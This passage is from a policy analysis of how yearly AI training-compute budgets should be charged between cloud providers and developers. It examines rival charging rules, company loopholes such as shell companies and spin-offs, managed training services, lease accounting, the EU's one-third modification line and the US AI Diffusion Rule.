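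The larger problem is that the clouds would have nothing to report, because the provider rule doesn't limit how much A rents and all three clouds are within their own budgets. Banking law made it a crime for customers to split large transactions to avoid reports. A compute law could likewise forbid a developer to train with more than 10 across all its clouds, but the regulator would then have to add up A's rented compute, as the customer rule requires.

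### Spinning off data centres

P can also gain room under the limit by splitting in two. If it moves the data centre that A uses into a new company, Q, P's account falls from 11.2 to 5.0 and Q's is 6.2. Both now pass, although the same chips have done the same work. If P still owns Q, the regulator can combine their accounts, as it would for A and a wholly owned shell company. P could avoid that by giving the shares in Q to its own shareholders. If no shareholder owns enough shares to control both companies, they would no longer be affiliates.

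The cost of chips would not deter P, because Q takes over chips that P has already bought. A could do something similar by selling its own data centre to an independent company and renting it back. This sale leaves A's account unchanged under the customer rule but reduces it from 6.0 to zero under the provider rule. Such deals might not look contrived, since technology companies already own some hardware jointly with outside investors.

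The regulator could make P and Q share P's old budget. It would need a record of which company operated each chip before the split. The register in the MIRI draft is a suitable model. Governments would register the chips in every covered cluster by location, type and, where possible, serial number, update the register at least every 90 days, and give 14 days' notice before any transfer. The draft also forbids governments to break up or reassign clusters to escape monitoring. Scher and colleagues designed these provisions to track hardware, but the regulator could use the same kind of register to identify a company's successors.

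The regulator would still have to distinguish a spin-off from an ordinary sale. If a genuine newcomer buys half of an operator's chips and receives a full budget, the operator has a reason to arrange such sales. If the newcomer instead inherits half of the operator's budget, it starts with a smaller allowance than a competitor that bought new chips. Giving every operator a fixed allowance per chip would avoid both results, since dividing a company would then gain nothing. But a company could then raise its ceiling by buying more chips, which an entity-wide budget is supposed to prevent.

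### Refusing a rival

Many cloud providers compete with the developers they serve. When the provider is charged, every unit of compute that P rents to A for training reduces what P's own laboratory can use that year. If P wants to expand its own training from 5.0 to 10, it has to turn A away completely. Under the customer rule, P could expand and still serve A, because A's run would not count against P's budget.

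This could matter most to developers that own few chips. Under the provider rule, Google could refuse Anthropic training capacity and truthfully say that it needed the allowance for its own models. Heim and colleagues expected the duties they proposed to have only limited effects on competition, partly because few customers would be subject to them. A charge is different because it most affects the few large developers that compete with the clouds' own laboratories.

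A could rent from a cloud provider that has no laboratory and so could rent out its whole budget of 10. This works if such providers have enough suitable chips, but they may charge more than A's first choice or use chips that A's software wasn't written for.

Alternatively, the regulator could require P to treat A as it treats its own laboratory. Heim and colleagues note that many industries restrict how a platform's owner may operate on it, and suggest that similar rules might suit cloud computing. But if P has 5.0 left and both A and P's laboratory want it, somebody has to decide what equal treatment means. Separate budgets for hosting and for P's own training would be simpler. P's laboratory would then gain nothing if P refused A, although P might try to present the laboratory as an outside customer and use both budgets.

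### Small customers and unidentified jobs

A general-purpose cloud provider could use up its budget without hosting any large developers. A customer that trains on 100 chips for 30 days at 40% utilisation uses about 0.01. About 480 such customers would use up the 5.0 that P has left, and P would then have to refuse the next university or hospital that wanted to train a small model.

An exemption would solve most of this. Egan and Heim expect nearly all customers to use either far less compute than a frontier threshold or roughly that much or more. If the regulator ignored any customer that trained with less than 0.02 in a year, all 480 would drop out of P's account. A would have to spread its 6.2 run over more than 300 accounts to qualify. P is well placed to notice such a split, since Heim and colleagues consider it relatively straightforward to detect a run distributed across one provider's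 data centres. Under the provider rule, however, P would benefit from treating the accounts as unrelated, because it would collect the rent and avoid the charge.

The same conflict arises when P reports what its customers are doing. P often doesn't know whether rented chips are training a model or answering users' requests, which a training budget would leave out. It could ask A, but both gain if A describes training as something else, because A keeps the chips and P keeps its allowance. The provider rule therefore gives P a reason to conceal what it finds, as well as a reason to look closely at what it hosts. Heim and colleagues warn that cloud providers and developers with close financial ties have unusually strong incentives to collude on false reports. The provider rule would extend a similar incentive to companies with no such ties.

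The regulator could counter this by counting all rented chip time as training at peak speed until P proves otherwise. A's run would then count as 15.6 instead of 6.2, which alone would put P over its budget, so P would have a strong reason to obtain proof of the true figure. The same rule would apply to a bank or hospital that rented a large cluster only to run finished models on confidential data. If the customer refused to let P collect the evidence, P would have to count the work as training or turn the customer away.

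## The case for charging both, or dividing the charge

A developer can escape the customer rule by creating more customers and the provider rule by using more cloud providers. A regulator could try to stop both by charging the full run to the customer and again to the provider. This double-charge rule would put A's account at 12.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and P's at 11.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A split rule would instead divide the run's 6.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP between them.

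| Rule | A's account | P's account | Total of the two | Over the budget of 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Customer rule | 12.2 | 5.0 | 17.2 | A |
| Provider rule | 6.0 | 11.2 | 17.2 | P |
| Double-charge rule | 12.2 | 11.2 | 23.4 | Both |
| Even split | 9.1 | 8.1 | 17.2 | Neither |

The charge could also stay with P by default until a named customer accepts it. P's account would then match the provider rule before the acceptance and the customer rule after it.

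### Two charges for one run

The double-charge rule stops several kinds of evasion that work against a single charge. If two shell companies both rent from provider P, their combined use would still put P over its limit. If customer A rents from three clouds, or P moves the data centre into a new company, A would still be over its own limit.

A can get around the double-charge rule by combining shell companies with several clouds. Suppose A sets up three shells, and each rents 6.2 from a different cloud that has used 3.0 for its own training. Each shell's account is then 6.2, each cloud's is 9.2 and A's is 6.0, so all seven pass, although A has used 24.6 in total. The amount rented cannot exceed the customers' combined spare allowance or the clouds' combined spare allowance, whichever is smaller. A can raise the customers' allowance as far as it likes by adding shells, but these three clouds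 have only 21 to spare, which is also the limit under the provider rule. The double-charge rule is still an improvement because A has to hide its connection to the shells, whereas under the provider rule it could rent from all three clouds openly.

The cost of the second charge falls on honest rentals too. Two companies with budgets of 10 can train with 20 between them if each uses its own chips. If one rents an amount R from the other, that amount uses up 2R of their combined allowance, so the most they can train with is

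20 − R

With a rental of 6.2, A and P can use at most 13.8 in total, because each can use only 3.8 on its own chips. The effect is larger if developers own no chips. Five developers that rent from a single cloud have budgets totalling 50, but the cloud can host only 10, or 2 each. If they bought their own chips, they could use the full 50.

Charging both would give developers a strong reason to own hardware, although A would have to spend about seven times as much to buy 20,000 chips as to rent them for one run. OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent nearly everything, would suffer most. Google and Meta could train on their own chips and be charged once.

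### Larger budgets

A regulator could raise the budgets to make up for the second charge. In the example, the accounts add up to 23.4 for 17.2 of real training, a ratio of 1.36. Raising both budgets by 36%, to 13.6, would let A and P go ahead. But if the companies stopped renting from each other, each could then train with 13.6 on its own chips, for a total of 27.2, compared with the 20 that the original budgets allowed. The right increase depends on how much companies rent, and they would rent less if that let them avoid the second charge.

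It would be better to raise only the allowance for hosting. Suppose P has an allowance of 10 for its own laboratory and another of 8 for customers. A's run fits within P's hosting allowance, so only A's own allowance prevents it. However, P would have little reason to check how hard A runs the chips, because P has room for the run even if A understates the utilisation. A hosting allowance of 5 would give P a reason to check, but P would also have to turn away customers who had plenty of their own allowance left. The second charge influences P mainly when P is close to its limit, which is also when P has to turn away honest customers.

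### Emissions that two companies report

Greenhouse gas accounting deliberately allows two companies to report the same emissions. The GHG Protocol, a set of standards that many companies use to report their emissions, sorts them into three "scopes". Scope 1 covers emissions from sources the company owns or controls, such as its boilers and vehicles. Scope 2 covers emissions from generating the electricity, heat and cooling it buys. Scope 3 covers other emissions connected with its business, including those of its suppliers and customers.

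The GHG Protocol (2022) states that a customer's scope 3 emissions from leased assets include the owner's scope 1 and scope 2 emissions. The Chancery Lane Project's model contract clause, *Allocating Scope 1, 2 and 3 Emissions for Leased Assets*, applies this to equipment that the owner operates. The owner measures the emissions as its own scope 1 or 2, and the customer reports them as scope 3.

Suppose generating the electricity for A's run released 20,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide. If A and P followed this approach, P would report those tonnes in scope 2 and A would report the same tonnes in scope 3. Adding the two figures would double-count the emissions, but the two are kept in separate scopes. Both figures are useful, since P could buy cleaner electricity and A could rent less computing time. One company's report doesn't reduce what the other is allowed to emit.

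A cap would change this, because if each company needed a permit for every tonne it reported in any scope, A and P would need permits for 40,000 tonnes. The regulator would have to issue extra permits or accept that leased equipment could emit only half as much as equipment its owner used. The double charge on compute creates the same problem, though this comparison is an inference because the GHG Protocol is a reporting standard and doesn't limit emissions.

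A compute budget could use the separate scopes without charging for the same training twice. A would report the 12.2 of training it ordered, and all of it would count against A's budget. P would report 5.0 of its own training, which would count against P's budget, and 6.2 of hosted training, which would not. Both companies would report the run, so the regulator could compare their figures, and the charges would still total 17.2. But P would again have no allowance at stake, so the regulator would need penalties for false reports.

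The regulator would also have to set the boundary between the two categories. Under the GHG Protocol, the scope of a leased asset's emissions depends partly on how a company chooses to define the limits of its organisation. Deloitte's *7.3 Lessee Accounting for Emissions From Leased Assets* gives the example of a company that leases cars for its employees. If the company uses financial control, and its accounts treat the cars as the lessor's, their emissions fall in scope 3. If it uses operational control, and it decides how the cars are used, emissions from the fuel they burn would normally fall in its scope 1. A company with a compute budget would choose whichever definition kept the training off its account. If A chose financial control and P chose operational control, each might conclude that the run belonged to the other.

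### Sharing one charge

The split rule avoids double counting because the shares add up to the compute actually used. It also reflects the fact that a training run needs both a developer and somebody's chips. Under an even split, however, A is charged 9.1 and passes, even though it used 12.2 to train its own models.

The extra room comes from P's unused allowance. Under the customer rule, A has 4.0 left and can rent 4.0. Under an even split, each unit it rents uses only half a unit of its allowance, so it can rent 8.0. If A sold its own chips and rented everything, it could train with 20, provided that its clouds had 10 to spare between them. A developer that rents everything and bears a share x of the charge can reach

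B ÷ x

or 12.5 if its share is 80% and 40 if its share is 25%. A split therefore raises the ceiling for any developer that rents, and raises it most for one that owns no chips.

This may not matter to a regulator that only wants to limit the industry's total. With budgets of 10 each, A and P still can't exceed 20 between them. But a budget meant to limit individual developers would fail to do so.

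The split also gives P only a weak reason to check on A. If A falsely claims a utilisation of 25%, P expects its account to reach 6.9 but finds that it has reached 8.1, and both figures are well within P's budget.

Letting A and P negotiate their shares makes matters worse, since they would choose shares that let them both pass. In the example, A's share could be anything from about 19% to 65%. P would presumably ask for a higher rent in return for taking more of the charge, so A would in effect be buying allowance from P, as companies buy permits in an emissions trading scheme. A regulator that wanted to allow such trading could do so openly by charging the run to A and letting A buy the missing 2.2 from any company with allowance to spare, whether or not that company rented out chips.

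### Partners as a single developer

Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, offer a narrower case for joint responsibility. They propose seven principles for measuring the cost and compute of an AI model, so that developers cannot avoid legal thresholds by undercounting. Their definition of a developer can include several legal entities "in formal partnership", and the developer must count the compute from its own activities, purchases and partnerships.

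An ordinary rental looks like a purchase, so A would count it. P would not become a developer just by supplying the chips, since the paper's definition of development excludes buying hardware. So for ordinary rentals, the paper is closer to the customer rule than to a double charge. P would become part of the developer only if it joined A in a formal partnership to create the model.

This definition prevents partners from staying under a threshold by splitting a model's training between them. Suppose A trains a model with 6.0 and a partner, D, continues the training with another 6.0. Each part is below a threshold of 10, but Casper and colleagues would count 12.0 for the finished model. They would also count the training of a "teacher" model whose outputs the partners used to train a smaller one. Narrower counts can omit this compute. For example, they note that the widely quoted $6 million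 cost of the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 excludes the compute for another DeepSeek model that helped to train it.

The paper deals with thresholds for models, so it doesn't cover what budget a partnership should have. If A and P became partners, the regulator could pool their budgets into a limit of 20, and their combined 17.2 would pass. This has the same weakness as a split, because A could use P's spare allowance. A separate budget of 10 for the partnership would be even looser, since A and P could form a new partnership for every run. The regulator could instead give the two companies a single budget of 10, but they would exceed it by 7.2, mostly because of training unrelated to the partnership.

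Charging the joint run in full to each partner avoids these problems and is easier to justify than a double charge on rentals. P gives up the chips at the end of an ordinary rental and gets no model, whereas if both partners keep the weights, each has gained the capability that the 6.2 produced. The same treatment would suit a consortium. The accounts would still total more than the real amount, but the excess would reflect the number of companies that had gained the model.

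The definition does not cover informal arrangements. Casper and colleagues note that it would stop companies with a formal agreement from passing a partly trained model between them through public releases. Suppose A and D have only an informal understanding. A trains a model with 6.2 and publishes the weights, and D trains it further with another 6.2. The paper exempts the compute used to produce openly available resources, partly because anyone can use them. It suggests counting that compute if the developer itself released the resources recently, for example in the previous six months, but D did not release this model. D would therefore count only 6.2 for a model trained with 12.4.

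In a yearly budget, A's account would already include the first 6.2, so no compute would be missing. The companies would still have shared the cost of a larger model without both being charged for all of it. If A paid D for its part, the payment might reveal the arrangement, but an exchange of favours would be harder to find. Casper and colleagues recommend separate thresholds for cost and compute partly because auditors can check what a developer paid an outside supplier even when the supplier's compute use is unknown.

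### The warning in the AI Diffusion Rule

A regulator can also make both companies answerable for a run without counting it twice. The United States took a step in this direction in January 2025. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers US export controls, issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It restricted exports of advanced chips and of the weights of the most advanced closed models.

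AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) reproduces a "red flag" that the rule added to the bureau's guidance on knowing one's customer. It warned cloud providers about helping to train a model covered by the new controls for a company that was headquartered, or whose ultimate parent was headquartered, outside a list of approved countries. If the customer later sent the weights abroad without the necessary licence, there was a substantial risk that the provider would have "aided and abetted" the violation. The provider was supposed to ask whether the customer intended to export the model and, if so, apply for a licence or tell the customer to get one.

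The warning took this indirect route because the bureau did not consider renting out computing power an export. It had previously advised that a company providing computing capacity doesn't ship or transmit goods, software or technology to the user, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The customer's export of the weights would be the main violation, and the cloud provider would be responsible for having helped.

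The government never enforced the rule. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Department of Commerce announced that it would not do so, according to GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026). A new rule formally rescinded most of it on 19 November 2026, Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports. It also removed the controls on model weights, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), so the category of models the warning referred to no longer exists. There is no record of whether the warning would have made cloud providers more careful.

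A budget could divide responsibility in the same way. The regulator would charge 6.2 to A alone, but penalise P if it knew, or should have known, that A would exceed its limit. Unlike a second charge, the penalty would not reduce how much compute P could rent to customers with enough allowance.

The Diffusion Rule also had an exception for small purchases that came closer to a yearly budget. Each eligible buyer could receive chips with a total processing performance (TPP, the bureau's measure of computing power) of up to 26.9 million in a calendar year without a licence. That is roughly 1,700 H100s, by the conversion in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The limit applied to shipments from all exporters together, so a buyer could not get more by using several suppliers. Before shipping, an exporter had to obtain a certificate from the buyer that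 the new chips would not take the buyer over the limit, and then send it to the bureau. The buyer had to notify the bureau when it reached the limit.

The exception counted chips against their owner rather than counting training against the customer that rented them, but a compute budget could require a similar certificate. A would have to tell each of its three clouds how much training it had already ordered elsewhere, and could exceed its budget only by signing a false statement. Shell companies would remain a problem, because a new shell could truthfully certify that it had used no compute.

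### A charge that stays with the provider until a customer accepts it

The default-charge rule, which was devised for this comparison, would give P a stronger reason to obtain such a statement. When A books the chips, the regulator enters the expected compute on P's account. A can then file an acceptance that identifies A and the run. If A has enough allowance, the regulator moves the charge to A's account.

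Suppose A had used only 3.0 on its own chips. It could accept the charge of 6.2 and reach 9.2, while P's account returned to 5.0. P could rent to any number of such customers without using its own allowance, so the rental market would not shrink as it does under the double-charge rule. In the original example, the full run could not go ahead. A has used 6.0 and cannot accept the charge, and P cannot keep it because its account would reach 11.2. A foreign customer without an account could not accept a charge, so its training would stay on P's account instead of going unrecorded.

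The regulator would have to prevent A from accepting the charge for only part of its training. If A accepted 4.0 and P kept 2.2, their accounts would be 10.0 and 7.2, and both would pass, just as they would under a negotiated split. Requiring A to accept each rental in full would not be enough, because A could divide the run into two bookings and accept only one. If it used three clouds, it could accept nothing and leave each of them at 9.2. The law would therefore have to require every customer with an account to accept all of its rentals. The default charge would then apply only to customers that have no account or conceal who they are.

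An acceptance should also cover a stated amount. If A accepted 3.9 on the assumption of 25% utilisation and the chips ran at 40%, the other 2.3 would still be charged to P until A accepted it too. P would therefore have a reason to monitor the run, at least if P was short of allowance. If the acceptance covered whatever A eventually used, P could stop monitoring the run once A had signed.

A shell company with its own budget of 10 could still accept a run, and once the charge had moved, P would have no reason to ask who owned the company. The regulator could discourage this by returning the charge to P if it later discovered that the customer was a shell. P would then investigate its customers' owners before relying on their acceptances. But it might also refuse to rent to a genuine startup with little history, since a mistake could take 6.2 from its allowance long after the run had ended.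 Protecting P if it had made reasonable checks would reduce that risk, but some charges would then stay with the shells where A had put them.

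## Managed training services and who controls the run

In the example so far, cloud provider P supplies the chips and developer A does the training. Many cloud companies also offer to manage the machines, run the training code, supply a partly trained model to start from, or have their own engineers do the whole job. The case for charging A depends on A having decided what to train and having kept the result. Both become less certain as P takes over more of the work.

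### From bare machines to a model built to order

A customer that rents bare machines installs its own software and decides everything that happens on the chips. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, rents out such machines through its EC2 service. A managed cluster, such as AWS's SageMaker HyperPod, adds software from the provider that links the machines and helps deal with breakdowns. According to AWS's setup guide *Amazon Nova Forge*, the customer chooses the groups of machines, creates the cluster and connects to it. AWS takes over some of the maintenance, but the customer still decides what to train.

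Tinker, a service from the US startup Thinking Machines Lab, takes over much more of the engineering. The customer writes a short program that runs on an ordinary computer and contains the data, the loss function (the measure of error that training tries to reduce) and the training loop. On each pass, the loop instructs the service to run some data through the model, calculate how the weights should change, and then change them. According to the company's *Tinker Documentation*, the service spreads this work over many chips and handles hardware failures, but carries out exactly the computation the customer specified. The customer also decides how long the run lasts, since training continues as long as the program keeps sending instructions. However, Thinking Machines Lab's *Service Terms of Use* (2026) allow the company to throttle or suspend access at any time.

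Tinker limits the training method to low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights alone and trains a much smaller set of additional ones. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), this is faster and needs less infrastructure than changing the whole model, but often gives poorer results. Customers that adapt an open model, one whose weights are public, can download the result and use it elsewhere.

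AWS put Nova Forge on general sale in December 2025 for customers who want to adapt Nova, Amazon's own family of closed models. The customer picks a checkpoint, which is a copy of a Nova model saved at one of several stages of training, and continues training it on its own data, which it can mix with data selected by Amazon. It uses Amazon's "recipes", or ready-made training settings. AWS lists as customers Reddit, which is replacing several content-moderation models with one, and the chipmaker GlobalFoundries, which wanted a model that could work with its private code. Amazon's Nova team has to approve each subscription, according to AWS's *Nova Forge access and setup*, but an approved customer chooses its own project.

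AWS keeps the weights, and its service terms forbid customers to extract them from its AI services, including Nova Forge. The analyst firm Info-Tech Research Group notes that AWS's documentation doesn't describe a way to export them. Customers can run the finished model on Amazon Bedrock, AWS's service for hosting models. The Bedrock terms give a customer exclusive use of a model it has customised, and AWS may access that model only to run the service or comply with the law.

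In the most fully managed arrangement, the provider's staff build the model. AWS Professional Services, AWS's consulting arm, does custom work that can include machine learning. Its standard terms give the client a licence to the documents and software that AWS develops, and leave AWS free to build and sell similar products. The terms define software as source code, object code, sample code and scripts, so it is unclear whether a trained model's weights would qualify. The client's order can override these terms, and for a large model it would probably have to specify who owns the weights.

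| Service | Who chooses the data | Who chooses the method and length | Who holds the weights | Who may use them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bare machines (EC2) | Customer | Customer | Customer | Customer |
| Managed cluster (HyperPod, with the customer's own model) | Customer | Customer | Customer | Customer |
| Training interface (Tinker, with an open model) | Customer | Customer, but only with LoRA | Thinking Machines, until the customer downloads them | Customer, under the original model's licence |
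| Adapting a closed model (Nova Forge) | Customer, with the option of adding Amazon's data | Customer, using Amazon's recipes | AWS | Customer, but only on AWS |
| Model built to order (AWS Professional Services) | Depends on the order | Depends on the order | Depends on the order | Depends on the order |

In the first four rows, the customer decides what the chips are used for and is the only company with a right to use what the run adds. The customer rule still makes sense there, even though Thinking Machines and AWS do much of the technical work. In the last row, it may be untrue that the customer trained the model.

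Many managed jobs are too small to matter to a budget anyway. One model available on Tinker uses 22 billion of its 235 billion parameters for each token, a word or part of a word. A common estimate of training compute is six operations per active parameter per token, so training it on a billion tokens takes roughly

6 × 22 billion × 1 billion ≈ 1.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP

and somewhat less with LoRA. A customer could run about 1,500 such jobs in a year before reaching 0.02 (in units of 10²⁵ FLOP, as before), the small-customer exemption considered for the provider rule. The difficult cases are large ones, such as a customer that continues training from an early checkpoint or orders a whole model.

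### Control of the chips in lease accounting

Accountants face a similar question when a company uses equipment it doesn't own. Under the international standard for leases, the IFRS Foundation's *IFRS 16*, a contract contains a lease if the customer pays for the right to control the use of an identified asset for a period of time. According to *Topic 207*, a guide from the accounting firm BDO, the customer must have both the right to substantially all the economic benefits from using the asset and the right to direct its use. An asset does not count as identified if the supplier can in practice swap it for another throughout the contract and would benefit from doing so.

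The IFRS Foundation illustrates this with a contract for ten rail cars over five years. The contract specifies the cars, and the supplier can replace them only when they need servicing or repair. The customer decides how to use the cars and has exclusive use of them even when they aren't carrying its goods, so it has leased them. It has not leased the engine that pulls them, because the contract doesn't specify one.

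A's rental from P could pass the same test. Suppose the contract lists the 20,000 chips in one hall of P's data centre and lets P replace only those that break. A is entitled to all 43.2 million chip-hours, including any it leaves idle, and decides what to run. A therefore controls the chips, and a budget that used the test would charge A. IFRS 16 lets companies choose simpler accounting for short leases, but a 90-day lease still meets its definition of a lease. A budget that used this definition would need to leave out the short-lease option.

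Tinker would probably fail the first step of the lease test, because its standard terms don't reserve particular chips for a customer, and Thinking Machines can provide some or all of the service on another company's infrastructure. The chips are like the engine in the rail example. If there is no lease, the test would assign the compute to Thinking Machines, or to the company whose chips it uses. But Tinker's customer chooses the data and the length of the run, just as A does.

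The IFRS 16 lease test is meant to settle how companies account for equipment, so it can give different answers for runs that produce the same model. If provider P's contract let it move customer A's job between data centres, and P could save on electricity by doing so, A might no longer have a lease. Companies would presumably add such a clause whenever it moved the charge to the one with more of its budget left. The test also covers the benefits a customer gets during the period of use. The main benefit of a training run is a model that somebody can use for years afterwards, so a budget has to take into account who may use the weights after the rental ends.

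The right to direct an asset's use is still a helpful idea if the regulator applies it to the training run instead of the chips. The regulator would then ask who decides what to train and when to stop, and who may use the result. A would be responsible for its run on P's machines, and Tinker and Nova Forge customers would be responsible for theirs, although a Nova Forge customer can use the resulting model only on AWS.

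### The compute already inside a base model

Customers of Tinker and Nova Forge start with a base model that someone else trained. A budget that counts only the new training leaves out most of the compute behind the finished model. But adding the base model's compute to every customer's account would count the same run many times, as would adding it to every licensee's account. If 50 customers each used 0.1 units of compute to adapt a model trained with 6.2 units, their accounts would total 315 units, of which only 5 would be new training.

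A budget should therefore count only the new training and leave the earlier run on the account it was charged to. The regulator then also doesn't have to trace which earlier models contributed to a model. Thinking Machines, for example, released its own model, Inkling, in July 2026 and lets Tinker customers adapt it. In the last phase of Inkling's training, the company used data generated by open models, including Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026). A customer that adapts Inkling therefore builds on computation by at least two other companies, one of which may be outside the regulator's reach.

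The drawback is that access to a strong base model becomes very valuable. Suppose P trains a model with 4.0, stops early, and lets A finish it with 2.2. A is charged 2.2 for a model that took 6.2 to train. If P offers the same checkpoint to every subscriber, as Amazon does with Nova Forge, the arrangement is much like licensing finished weights. If A agreed in advance to buy the checkpoint, the regulator should charge A for the full 6.2, as it would for finished weights ordered in advance.

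If A mixes data supplied by P with its own, the compute used to train on both belongs to A's run, since A chose the mixture. If P used a model to generate its data, the regulator would charge the compute used to generate it to P, since P did that work. It would charge P only once, however many customers use the data later.

### The EU's one-third line

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), under which a client can be the model provider of a model it commissions, also cover modified models. An outside company normally becomes the model provider of a modified model if it modifies the model using more than a third of the compute used to train the original. Its duties then cover only the modification. This threshold doesn't apply to the original developer or anyone working on its behalf, because their later training is part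 of the same model's lifecycle, according to the law firm Orrick's summary, *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025).

If the original model took 6.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, a third of that is about 2.07 × 10²⁵. A could use 2.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP to adapt it without becoming a model provider, but would normally become one at 2.1 × 10²⁵. If A could not be expected to know the original figure and could not estimate it, the cutoff would instead be a third of a legal threshold. For a model with systemic risk, that threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP, so the cutoff would fall to about 0.33 × 10²⁵. Customers adapting a closed model are the most likely to lack the original figure, since the developer may not publish it.

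When a customer adapts a model through a provider's interface, it is not always clear which of them has modified it. The Commission would decide case by case, and control of the weights may be an important factor. A customer that downloads its weights from Tinker has a good claim to be the modifier. On Nova Forge, AWS's custody of the weights might count towards treating Amazon as the modifier. If Amazon were the modifier, the work would be part of the original model's lifecycle and the one-third threshold would not apply.

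For a compute budget, who can use a model should matter more than who stores it. Amazon stores Reddit's model, but the Bedrock terms bar Amazon from using it in its own products. Charging Amazon for Reddit's training would use up Amazon's allowance without giving Amazon a new model to use.

The EU can leave smaller modifications without a new model provider because the original provider must still document the original model and manage its risks. A budget that charged nobody below the threshold would leave a large gap. A could adapt five models of this size with 2.0 each, using 10 in total, and its account would stay at zero. The Commission expected few modifications to cross the threshold at first, so most managed training would go uncharged.

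Charging the base model's developer for those modifications would close the gap, but the developer's account would then depend on what other companies did with its weights, which it couldn't control if the weights were public. It is better to charge the customer for all of the 2.0, and to exempt only customers whose total for the year is very small. The Commission chose a fraction because making the same change to a larger model takes more compute. That makes sense for deciding whether a model has changed significantly, but a budget measures how much compute an organisation has used, and 2.0 is the same amount whatever the size of the base model.

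Crossing the threshold also should not add the base model's training compute to the customer's charge. If it did, increasing a modification from 2.0 to 2.1 would raise the charge from 2.0 to 8.3, so developers would stop at 2.0.

### A provider's research under a client's name

Building models to order is a way around the customer rule that needs no shell company. P has used 5.0 and wants to do a 6.2 research run, which would take it to 11.2. It finds an insurance company, C, that has never trained a large model and so has its whole budget of 10 left. P agrees to "build" C a model, and P's researchers choose the data, the design and the length of the run. C gets a model for its call centre, and P keeps a copy of the weights.

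| Account | Own training | Work labelled as C's | Charge | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| P | 5.0 | | 5.0 | Passes |
| C | 0 | 6.2 | 6.2 | Passes |
| Training whose results P can use | 5.0 | 6.2 | 11.2 | |

Combining affiliates' accounts would not help, because C has its own owners and a real business. C would not otherwise use its allowance, so it might lend P its name in return for a discount on cloud services. P could repeat the arrangement with a bank and a supermarket chain.

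The best evidence against P would be any rights it kept to the weights, but providers normally keep few. Besides Bedrock's promise of exclusive use, Thinking Machines Lab promises not to use its customers' data, prompts or outputs to develop its own technology. If a customer adapts one of its models, Thinking Machines still owns the base model but makes no claim to the changes. A clause that let P put C's model into its own products would therefore be unusual.

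P may have good reason to retain some rights, such as ownership of a base model it trained earlier. It may also restrict how C uses the new version. Thinking Machines Lab's *Model Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) sets conditions for modified versions of the company's models as well as the originals, but limiting how customers use a model is different from having the right to use it.

The regulator could charge P for the run if P alone can use the weights. If both P and C can, it could charge each in full, as with partners who develop a model together. P's account would then be 11.2 and C's 6.2. To stay within its budget, P would have to give up its copy, so it would no longer gain an extra model from the arrangement. P could still hide a promise of the weights in a separate agreement.

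This doesn't cover a run that P wants only for what P can learn from it. P could try an untested training method on C's model, record how well it worked and delete its copy of the weights. The EU guidelines let developers leave out exploratory research that contributes to a model only through lessons people learn. An entity-wide budget has to include such research, along with discarded trial models.

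For research runs, the regulator would need to read the clauses on logs, test results and methods, but genuine contracts may also let the provider learn from the work. Thinking Machines may use technical and usage data, but not the customers' own content, for research and new products. AWS may sell products similar to those it builds for a client. There would be stronger evidence that a contract was not genuine if P paid most of the cost, could change the design without C's consent, or had no obligation to deliver a model that worked. A real client would want a specification and some remedy if the model failed to meet it.

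### A developer's team as an outside service

The provider rule encourages the opposite arrangement. Suppose A has used 6.0 on its own chips and wants to train another model with 6.2. It moves 200 researchers and a copy of its training code into a new company, T, which the researchers own. T rents 20,000 chips, takes over operating them and sells A a managed training service. If the law treats T as the cloud provider because it operates the chips and sells their use, T is charged 6.2 and A remains at 6.0. A receives the new model and could set up another company like T to train the next one.

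This weakens one of the main arguments for the provider rule, that a new cloud provider needs hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of chips. T can rent the chips for one run for about $86 million (the price assumed earlier), which A would have had to pay anyway. The regulator could instead charge the company that owns and maintains the data centre, but it would then also have to look past genuine services such as Tinker to the companies whose infrastructure they use.

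If the researchers control T, it is not A's affiliate, but the contract may show that it still operates as A's training department. For example, A might be T's only permitted customer, guarantee T's income or have the right to take the researchers back. T might lose its licence to the training code if T worked for anyone else, and A might have an option to buy T at a fixed price. Under Tinker's standard terms, by contrast, customers pay a published price, and either side may end the agreement at any time for any reason.

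None of these clauses proves evasion by itself, since a genuine startup may have one large customer and need a guaranteed income before it can rent chips. The regulator doesn't have to judge whether T is independent if it charges the compute to A, which ordered the model and may use it. A then can't use T to get around the budget.

T could object that it controlled the run because its own researchers chose the method and decided when to stop. P could argue that C controlled it because C signed the order and might have approved every technical decision, even without understanding any of them. Technical control is easy to move or imitate on paper. A company is less likely to give up the right to use the weights, because that right is usually what it wanted from the run. The right to use the weights is therefore the better guide when the two conflict, except for research that leaves no model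 worth keeping.

The regulator would need the signed contract in each case, since published terms may not apply to large customers. At Thinking Machines, an enterprise agreement overrides the standard terms where they conflict, and an individual order does much the same at AWS Professional Services. For large managed runs, the regulator could require both the service provider and the customer to file the contract and declare any other agreement that gives someone rights to the weights or the results.

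## Compute-for-equity deals and the question of one entity or two

In the examples so far, cloud provider P has owned no part of developer A, but in practice the largest cloud companies own stakes in the developers that rent most from them. If P owned all of A, the rented run would be like Google DeepMind's use of Google's chips, and one budget would cover both companies. They would have separate budgets if P owned none of A. OpenAI and Anthropic fall in between, because their cloud providers own a minority of the shares but supply much of the compute.

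### Shares in exchange for chip time

Suppose P pays $100 million for new shares in A, and A promises to spend $86 million of it on P's cloud, the assumed rent for the 90-day run. The $86 million returns to P as revenue, so P gets the shares for $14 million plus the cost of operating the chips, and A gets a run it might not have been able to afford. P could also pay for the shares with credits for chip time instead of cash. The amount of training is the same either way, so a budget measured in FLOP doesn't depend on how A pays.

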